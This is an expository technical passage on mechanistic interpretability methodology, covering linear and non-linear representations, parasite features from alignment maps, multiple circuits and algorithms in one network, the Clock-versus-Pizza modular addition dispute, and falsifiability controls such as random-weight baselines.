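
The board game Othello provides a more instructive example of a representation mistakenly thought to be non-linear. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The model was never given the board, but probes could recover the position from its hidden states. Non-linear probes did this much better than linear ones, which distinguished black from white discs with only 62–75% accuracy. The model therefore seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

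Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy, and Nanda and colleagues could control the model's moves by adding vectors to its hidden state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 90.8% accuracy at the first of eight layers, rising to 99.5%.

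We can see why the labels matter by writing them as numbers. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × p.

The colour c is +1 exactly when m and p are equal. If the network stores m and p along separate directions, no linear probe can decode c, for the same reason that none could decode whether x1 = x2 from the raw inputs.

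The restriction to linear maps was useful here because it favoured one set of variables over another, while an unrestricted map would have found both. But we could also get around the restriction by redefining the variables until a linear map worked. Replacing (c, p) with (m, p) is itself an invertible non-linear change, which we have moved from the alignment map into the algorithm. In this case the new variables were more than convenient, since the rules for legal moves depend on whether a disc belongs to the player to move, not on its colour, and the interventions worked. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

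### Codes that no linear map can separate

Small recurrent networks provide a real counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained networks to memorise a sequence of symbols and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden coordinates, used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by magnitude. The researchers call this an onion representation because the positions form layers of different sizes.

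A single number is enough to show the difficulty. Code two symbols as t1 and t2, each +1 or −1, and store

h = t1 + 0.1 t2.

The four possible sequences give h values of 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. We can recover t1 by thresholding h at zero, but no single threshold recovers t2, because its value alternates as h decreases. A linear map can't give each symbol its own coordinate either, because it can only rescale h. If we copy h from another run, we copy both symbols. To replace t1 alone, we have to split h into its sign and the remainder, which is a non-linear operation.

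The larger networks, with 128 coordinates or more, learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so the onion may result from having too few coordinates. Language models have thousands, and they also normalize each hidden state before a layer uses it, which removes its overall length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 hardly affected the probes' accuracy, while probes given only the length were near chance. This is evidence against one simple kind of magnitude code for the concepts tested, but these comparisons could miss an onion confined to a few directions.

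In the later version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues write that there is "no known example" of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear code for a causal variable. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Sangwoo Kim, May 2026) may describe one. It reports that a non-linear map could control whether two models declined requests, while a linear map trained the same way had little effect.

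This isn't a clear case. Other linear methods control the same behaviour about as well, although they make much larger changes, so Kim's training procedure may have missed a linear code. An expressive map can also create an effect by itself, as reversible networks did with untrained models. Kim replies that the map worked only in the middle layers, so it wasn't powerful enough to succeed regardless of layer. That makes it less likely that the map created the whole effect, but the map may still have linked information the model wasn't using to a direction that controls its output.

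### A false match in two numbers

Linear maps can create such links too. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, g and n. The number g records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine), and n records its grammatical number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural). The network outputs a plural verb when n is above zero, regardless of g.

For a singular masculine subject, the state (g, n) is (−1, −1). We now re-describe it with

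u = g and v = n − g.

This map is linear and invertible, since g = u and n = u + v. Suppose we claim that u controls the verb, and test the claim by taking u from a sentence about a woman:

| | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | is |
| Base after the swap | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | are |

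Gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender. This apparent link comes from the change of coordinates. Holding v fixed means holding n − g fixed, so raising g by 2 also raises n by 2.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues give the general form of this error, which needs two directions in the hidden state. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs by some feature, as g does. A *steering direction* changes the output when we move along it, as n does. A *parasite feature* combines the two and behaves like a single variable under intervention, although the two directions have no causal connection in the model.

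### When a linear map can do this

Whatever linear map we choose, swapping one coordinate has a simple effect on the original hidden state:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The map reads the difference between source and base along one direction, r, and writes it along another, w. The only constraint is that r · w = 1. In the two-number case, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1).

To build a parasite, we read along the discriminative direction and write partly along the steering direction. Let a be the distance the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. The theorem then depends on five quantities:

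- D: the two groups of inputs lie beyond +D and −D along the discriminative direction, so they are more than 2D apart.
- S: the largest difference along that direction between two inputs in the same group.
- T: the output is settled once the state is beyond +T or −T along the steering direction.
- M: the farthest that any ordinary state lies from zero along the steering direction.
- G: the smallest gap between any ordinary state and these thresholds.

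A swap between groups has to carry the state past the opposite threshold wherever it started, so we need 2Da ≥ M + T. A swap within a group must not carry it across, so we need Sa < G. A suitable a exists if

G / S > (M + T) / (2D).

The two directions cannot be parallel, but they can be perpendicular and concern unrelated features. The inequality is easy to satisfy when the members of each group are close together and the groups are far apart. In the two-number case, every masculine subject has the same g, so swapping subjects within a group changes nothing and S is 0.

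The theorem needs one more condition, which Sutter and colleagues don't list. Their proof shows that a swap within a group leaves the network's output unchanged. That output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. In the two-number case it doesn't, because an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs would answer "are" for "The woman next to the counter". We can refute that claim without any intervention, so parasites are more dangerous when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

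### Gender and verbs in Pythia, carrying in Llama

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites of both kinds, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the whole hidden state, applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swapped one of those two.

The first task was the nonsensical rule about gender. All the sentences had singular subjects, and a successful swap from a feminine to a masculine subject had to make plural verbs more probable. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the map strongly affected new pairs in Pythia-1B, especially at layer 4, while rotations alone had a weaker effect. This gap varied between models. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, against 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 12 for the more flexible map and 13 for a rotation.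 A rotation may therefore have found a parasite in GPT-2 medium, although Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of the sums right. A natural algorithm adds the units, records whether to carry 1, and adds the carry to the tens. This means carrying 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change 91 to 81. This variable was proposed in an earlier benchmark as a plausible part of the model's computation. Searching with rotations failed to locate it, but searching with the slightly more flexible map succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

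Three further results suggest that this was a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues moved the hidden state to many points in the plane of the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the inputs lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.
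- They removed the plane from the hidden state altogether. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the untouched model and 99.12% on average after removing random planes.
- They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps.

The last result is the most damaging. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 3. If the same information can be made to control a change of 3, its control over a change of 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry.

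The removal experiment is weaker evidence by itself, because language models can compensate for missing parts. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama or in a non-linear form. However, it fits the account in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the same model has largely computed its sums by layer 18. If that also holds for these prompts, a carry at layer 20 would come too late to be useful, even though whether there was one can still be read from the hidden state.

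### The dispute over subspace illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction separates the inputs but can't affect the output, because it lies in the *null space*, the set of directions that have no effect on later computation. The dormant direction can affect the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Swapping along a line between them carries the difference between inputs from the disconnected direction into the dormant one, where it can affect the output.

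Sutter and colleagues summarise the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues considered such a match unfaithful because it exploits the null space. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in the null space. (Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of distributed alignment search, is an author of both papers.)

A small example supports the reply. Suppose a network stores one bit twice, as (b, b), and later layers read only the first copy. The bit varies along (1, 1), and the second component of that direction lies in the null space. Swapping along (1, 1) changes both copies exactly as a different input would, so the result isn't illusory. Using the null space is therefore not a reliable sign of error. We should instead check whether the part that affects the output normally varies with the feature. It does here, but in the two-number case n doesn't vary with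 g.

Parasites are a broader class than these illusions. The discriminative direction need not lie in the null space, so it can encode something the model uses for another task. The steering direction need not be dormant either. Grammatical number, for example, is constant in the nonsensical task only because every subject is singular, and the model routinely uses it elsewhere.

This also limits what we can learn by checking whether an intervention produces unusual activations. Grant and colleagues (2025) call these *divergent representations* and distinguish harmless divergence, which stays in the null space, from pernicious divergence, which activates normally inactive pathways. In the two-number case, the swap from the woman to the man gave the state (+1, +1), which is also the state for "The women next to the counter", so a check for unusual states would not flag it. The opposite swap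 gives (−1, −3), which no subject produces, so the check would flag it.

### Rotations, linear maps and non-linear maps

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which makes a parasite harder, but not impossible, to build. If the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular, a rotation can pass on at most half of the difference between source and base. In the two-number case, it can move the state from (−1, −1) only as far as (0, 0), which isn't enough to make n positive.

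But suppose gender were stored as −3 or +3. The base is then (−3, −1), the source is (3, −1), and a swap at 45 degrees to both axes gives (0, 2), which makes the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can find a parasite whenever the groups are tight enough and D is greater than M + T, which means that the unused feature is large compared with the one that controls the output.

That protection depends on the scale we measure in. If g is a ReLU-like neuron with no outgoing weights, tripling its incoming weights doesn't change what the network does, but it can turn a failed match into a successful one. Every invertible linear map on an attention head's values is a symmetry of the network, so if we allow rotations there but exclude other linear maps, the verdict will depend on how someone wrote down the weights. The residual stream of a model with RMSNorm is different, because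 the lengths of its vectors affect the computation.

General linear maps also have a legitimate use. Suppose a network stores x1 along (1, 0) and x2 along (1, 1), so that its state is (x1 + x2, x2). To change x1 and leave x2 alone, we have to read along (1, −1) and write along (1, 0). No rotation can do this, because the variables aren't stored at right angles. When a linear map succeeds where rotations fail, the network may store its variables this way, or the map may have introduced a parasite.

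The table compares the classes for a swap of one coordinate. The numbers are for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Class | What the swap can do | Adjustable numbers | What the map can supply by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Read and write along one direction | 4,095 | A link of limited strength between unrelated directions |
| Invertible linear maps | Read along one direction and write along another | 8,190 | A link of any strength |
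| All invertible maps | Make a change that depends on the whole of both states | No limit | Any pattern of answers the network can produce |

The last step is much larger than the one before it. Swapping one coordinate under a linear map moves every base state along the same line, by an amount that depends only on that coordinate. This works for variables that shift the answer in the same way for every base, such as a carry that adds 10. It doesn't work for "both equalities", where the effect of changing B1 depends on B2. That is why the circuit that copies D2 matched that algorithm only under a non-linear map. A match under linear maps is therefore better evidence when the algorithm's variables interact than when one of them acts as a simple switch.

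## Can one network implement several algorithms at once?

Restricting the admissible class C excludes many matches, but several algorithms may still fit the same network. For example, even if C contains only groups of neurons, the thirteen-neuron network implements "both equalities" and also "left equality", which we get by leaving out B2. We could also leave out B1, or both variables. All four descriptions are true, and they differ only in how much detail they give.

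### Coarser descriptions and rival ones

Other algorithms are rivals. Take XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two bits A and B is 1. Two formulas for it are:

- *P and Q*, where P = (A or B) and Q = (not both A and B);
- *R or S*, where R = (A but not B) and S = (B but not A).

Suppose one researcher claims that a neuron holds P, and another claims that it holds R. We can test both claims by copying the neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). P changes from 0 to 1 while Q stays at 1, so "P and Q" predicts an output of 1. R is 0 on both inputs, so "R or S" predicts 0, which means at least one of the researchers is wrong.

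The formulas can conflict even when their variables sit in different neurons. Suppose one layer has four neurons, which store exactly the bits P, Q, R and S. If we copy P from the run on input (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), the layer's state becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and "P and Q" requires the output 1. If we copy S from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (0, 1), the state is again (1, 1, 0, 0), but "R or S" requires 0. The later layers can give only one output for this state, so the network can't implement both formulas at this layer. However, real neurons can take more than two values, and most networks have several layers, so a real network may still be able to implement both.

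### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively. Their class C contains only groups of neurons and ranges of activation values, so the results don't depend on powerful alignment maps. They tried both of the strategies that researchers commonly use:

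- *Circuit first* means finding a part of the network, called a circuit, that does the task by itself, and then interpreting it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate to describe each neuron, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.
- *Algorithm first* means choosing an algorithm and then looking for its variables in the network. They listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two of them, "P and Q" and "R or S". Both matched perfectly. Altogether there were 159 ways of placing their variables that passed every interchange intervention.

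There are so many interpretations partly because a neuron's values can be divided in several ways. For example, a neuron that computes A + 2B has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four inputs. If we count everything above 0.5 as 1, the neuron computes "A or B". A threshold of 1.5 makes it a copy of B, and a threshold of 2.5 makes it "A and B". Later neurons may rule out some of these readings, but the choices that remain multiply across neurons.

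When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't leave a unique explanation either.

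These numbers overstate the real conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But both placements can be true if the network computes the same thing twice. And if two placements pass every swap, they can't contradict each other about any swap that both cover, since each swap has only one result in the network. They can conflict only about something the tests left out, such as other inputs or interventions.

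The circuit interpretations are weaker evidence. A circuit only has to work after the rest of the network has been removed, so the intact network may not use it.

### Different circuits in language models

In language models, researchers usually let a program search for the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether different circuits found this way carry out different computations. In their copying task, a list of words starts to repeat, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. There were five conditions, four that each drew words from a single frequency band, from rare to common, and one that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

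In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, most of the variation between circuits came from the search itself. Two circuits for different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, and two circuits for the same band shared only 38%.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band served only that band. Adding them to a common core of connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In models with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Hidden states from different bands could also replace each other in interchange interventions. Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism, but they didn't test for differences at particular token positions or among features inside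 a component.

A control experiment in the same work gives a clear case of one network with two algorithms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The researchers detected this difference with the same analysis they had used to find one mechanism for all the word bands.

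Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits that perform indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied the search method, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late layers.

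Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same examples. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale argues that the circuits therefore aren't interchangeable, contrary to what Makou and colleagues found.

This doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses several algorithms. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of this size get only about half the examples right. Larger circuits do much better, but they still get different examples wrong. We would expect the same if each circuit were an incomplete copy of one mechanism with different parts missing. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that mostly recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale does give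 good reason to distrust a claim such as "the early layers do it" when it is based on a single search.

Different groups of neurons can also have the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, whereas replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

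A single variable with a distributed encoding could explain this. The neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons shifts the model's preference by 1 unit, and the answer changes once the total exceeds 4. Any five neurons are then enough, so we can choose two separate groups of five. If the total had to exceed 7, we would need eight neurons, and any two groups of eight would overlap. Yavuz's results fit this explanation, since separate groups existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

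### Inputs that always agree

Which algorithms fit a network also depends on the inputs we test. Suppose a network copies x1 into one neuron, h1, and x2 into another, h2, and then outputs h1. We test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone claims that the network copies x2 into h1 and outputs h1. This claim correctly predicts every output, and also the effect of every swap of neuron values between the two runs. For example, copying h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) changes the output to 1, as the claim predicts.

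The swaps show that the output depends on h1, since swapping h2 has no effect. But they can't show which input h1 copies, because x1 and x2 are always equal. On the input (1, 0), the claim predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

Adding the condition "when x1 = x2" would make the claim's predictions correct, but the claim would still be wrong about the cause, because x2 has no influence on the output even when it equals x1. To learn how the network works, and not only what it will do on these inputs, we have to vary x1 and x2 separately.

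The same thing can happen with a whole step of an algorithm. Suppose we test hierarchical equality only on the eight binary inputs where x3 = x4. B2 is then always True, so the answer is whether x1 = x2. An algorithm that doesn't use x3 or x4 would match the thirteen-neuron network on all 64 combinations of base and source.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which training on a repeated input produces the wrong algorithm. It involves a *transcoder*, a replacement for one layer of a network that learns to reproduce the layer's output while keeping few of its own neurons active. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate:

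|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When the training inputs are random, the transcoder learns these same ReLU neurons. Olah then set about 5% of the inputs to the same vector p, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The correct method needs three active neurons for p, one for each nonzero coordinate. The transcoder instead learned a single neuron that detects p and outputs all of it. This uses fewer active neurons, but the original layer has no such neuron.

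We can see the difference by changing p slightly. Suppose the new neuron contributes p × ReLU(p · x − 2), and the others are silent near p. When the input is p, the dot product is 3, so the transcoder correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three coordinates. If we lower the third coordinate of the input to 0.9, the dot product falls to 2.9, and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) in those coordinates, whereas the original layer outputs (1, 1, 0.9).

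Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the layer's *Jacobian*, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Near p, each output of the original layer responds only to its own input, while the memorising neuron makes all three outputs respond to all three inputs. Matching the Jacobian removed the memorising neuron but left some of the other neurons slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as preliminary and suspects that an exact match would be undesirable in real models, where features are spread over many neurons.

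### The Clock and the Pizza

So far we have assumed that we can tell when two algorithms are different. The best-known dispute about this concerns addition modulo p, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when p is 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and concluded that different networks learn different algorithms.

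Both algorithms begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The *Clock* adds the two angles, using multiplication:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The *Pizza* averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

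cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The factor that sets this distance can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, because the 180-degree difference between opposite directions becomes a full turn of 360 degrees.

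On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300 and 90 degrees. The Clock adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies at 15 degrees and about 0.26 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees again.

Each algorithm then gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

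- Clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza causes trouble when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the two embeddings, the vectors that represent a and b. The two responses are identical in the Pizza because it uses only the sum of the embeddings. They generally differ in the Clock, where the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among inputs with the same a − b, relative to its variation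 over all inputs, and should be low for the Pizza.

| Measure | Expected for the Clock | Expected for the Pizza | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Below 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention, which always weights the two numbers in the same way, looks like a Pizza, and the other looks like a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

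If the gradients are exactly equal, they remain equal after any invertible linear change of the embeddings' coordinates. An intermediate value of the measure, such as 0.33, is guaranteed to stay the same only under a rotation, because other linear maps can change angles. A value close to 1 is therefore stronger evidence against the Clock than a low value is for it.

The constant-attention network also runs three copies of an algorithm at once, each on a circle with a different frequency, and adds up their scores. Zhong and colleagues found that it gets 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with all three. Each copy is weak on numbers that are nearly opposite on its circle, but those numbers are usually not opposite on another circle, so the other copies can compensate.

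### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13, must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

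McCracken and colleagues argue that the circles do something similar. With p = 66 and k = 11, numbers that have the same remainder on division by 6 land on the same point, so a neuron that is active only near one such point narrows down the answer. When k and p have no common factor, no two numbers share a point, but a neuron can still pick out a set of neighbours on the circle. They call such a set an *approximate coset*, and they call the whole method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

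A single circle separates the candidates poorly. With p = 59, the right answer scores 1 under the Clock formula, and its nearest neighbours on the circle score 0.994. More circles help because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to give a clear gap with high probability, and the number they found in trained networks grew roughly as log p. Their description is more than a restatement of the task, because some networks that perform the task do not fit it. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, for instance, use about p/2 frequencies, far more than the description predicts.

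McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Programmers regard it as one algorithm whether the program keeps its nodes in a queue or a linked list. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza are different ways to compute the features that the abstract algorithm needs. This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, since a coarse description and two finer ones can all be true.

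A later work from the same group does contradict them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They model the input to each neuron after the attention step as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

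so the neuron depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock as well as in the Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among neurons with the same frequency, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts.

This is strong evidence that the two networks represent the inputs in much the same way at that layer, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm, because networks with identical hidden states can respond differently to interventions. The two networks also still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures.

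Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extend their conclusion to a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. Its hidden states need four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a ring. They place this network in the same family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection isn't invertible: on a twelve-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus that both land at the centre of the disc. If C contains only invertible maps, the two representations are different.

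Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm thus depends on the grain of the description, that is, on which steps it records:

| What the description records | Are the Clock and the Pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | Yes, both add modulo p |
| Narrowing down the answer on several circles and combining the results | Yes, as McCracken and colleagues argue |
| How the two points on a circle are combined | No, one multiplies and the other averages |
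| The frequencies and the role of each neuron | No, and two training runs of the same design can differ too |

We can also record the output in more or less detail. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 11 + 3 both give 2. If we record only the winning answer, we can swap the Pizza's midpoints for these two sums without changing the recorded output. If we record the scores, the swap changes them, because the extra factor is 1 for the pair (1, 1) and 0.5 for the pair (11, 3). The Clock gives both pairs the same scores.

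### Why no single grain is right

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that we shouldn't expect one equivalence relation to settle such disputes. They point out that the way we describe two algorithms can determine whether they count as the same. Suppose we write the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm for a Turing machine that represents each number as a row of that many marks. The natural way to divide there is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. They therefore want a language that can express each procedure at its own level of detail. Causal models of networks need the same care, because a model can't distinguish two algorithms that differ only in variables it leaves out.

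Even at a suitable level of detail, whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on what we need the algorithm for. Suppose one program computes g and another computes f, and we want f(g(x)). We can compute all of g(x), store it, and run f on the result, or we can store none of it and run g again whenever f needs another character. If each program takes time proportional to the length of its input and very little memory, storing g(x) is fast but may need a lot of memory. Recomputing it needs little memory, but the running time can grow with the square of the input's length. Someone with strict limits on time or memory has to treat these as two algorithms, while someone with plenty of both may treat them as one.

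Fixing the purpose still doesn't guarantee an equivalence relation, because small changes can add up, as with quicksort's pivot. Blass and colleagues also describe a chain of small changes from mergesort to insertion sort, two standard sorting methods.

For modular addition, how detailed a description we need depends on our purpose. To predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong, we need to know whether it averages the two points, as the Pizza algorithm does, because that algorithm does poorly when the points are nearly opposite. The abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger p.

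## What keeps such a claim open to refutation?

A claim is open to refutation if some result we could obtain would count against it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying too much on intuition. Their examples were studies of single neurons and pictures that highlight the parts of an image a network responds to. Interchange interventions seem to be an improvement because a swap can give the wrong answer, but they are useful as tests only if they fail when the claim is false.

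### Empty claims

A claim is *empty*, relative to a test, if systems that lack the algorithm pass the test as often as systems that have it. To check for this, we need systems whose workings we know independently of the test, such as networks with random weights or programs compiled into weights.

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth:

odds after the pass = odds before × (pass rate with the algorithm / pass rate without it).

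The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose we start with a 0.2 probability that a network has the algorithm, or odds of 0.25. The pass rates below are only illustrative.

| Pass rate with the algorithm | Pass rate without it | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
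| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the claim is empty, and neither result changes the probability. Using reversible networks as alignment maps puts us close to that row, since they matched untrained Pythia models to an algorithm perfectly.

Passing two tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the systems that wrongly pass one tend to fail the other. So we need to know which mistakes each safeguard catches.

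### Choices made before the fit

Suppose a network without the algorithm has a 5% chance of passing at any one combination of layer, token and number of dimensions. If we try 20 combinations and report the best, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to at most 1.6, so a pass raises the probability that the network has the algorithm from 0.2 to at most 0.28.

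Mahale measured how much such choices matter in the search for circuits in GPT-2 small, using a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. Two different combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the most influential setting, the score used to evaluate circuits, reduced this only to 59.4%. Even when the statements mentioned only the layers and the circuits compared were the same size, the statements differed for 27.1% of pairs.

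Researchers therefore have to name the class C, the layer, the token, the number of dimensions, the search procedure and the passing score before they fit anything. This stops them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards, but it doesn't improve a bad choice. If C contains every invertible map, the claim is just as empty when they announce C in advance.

### Controls that should fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

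*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its hidden states correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it would not rule out effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network. To rule those out, we have to run the same analysis on a random network too.

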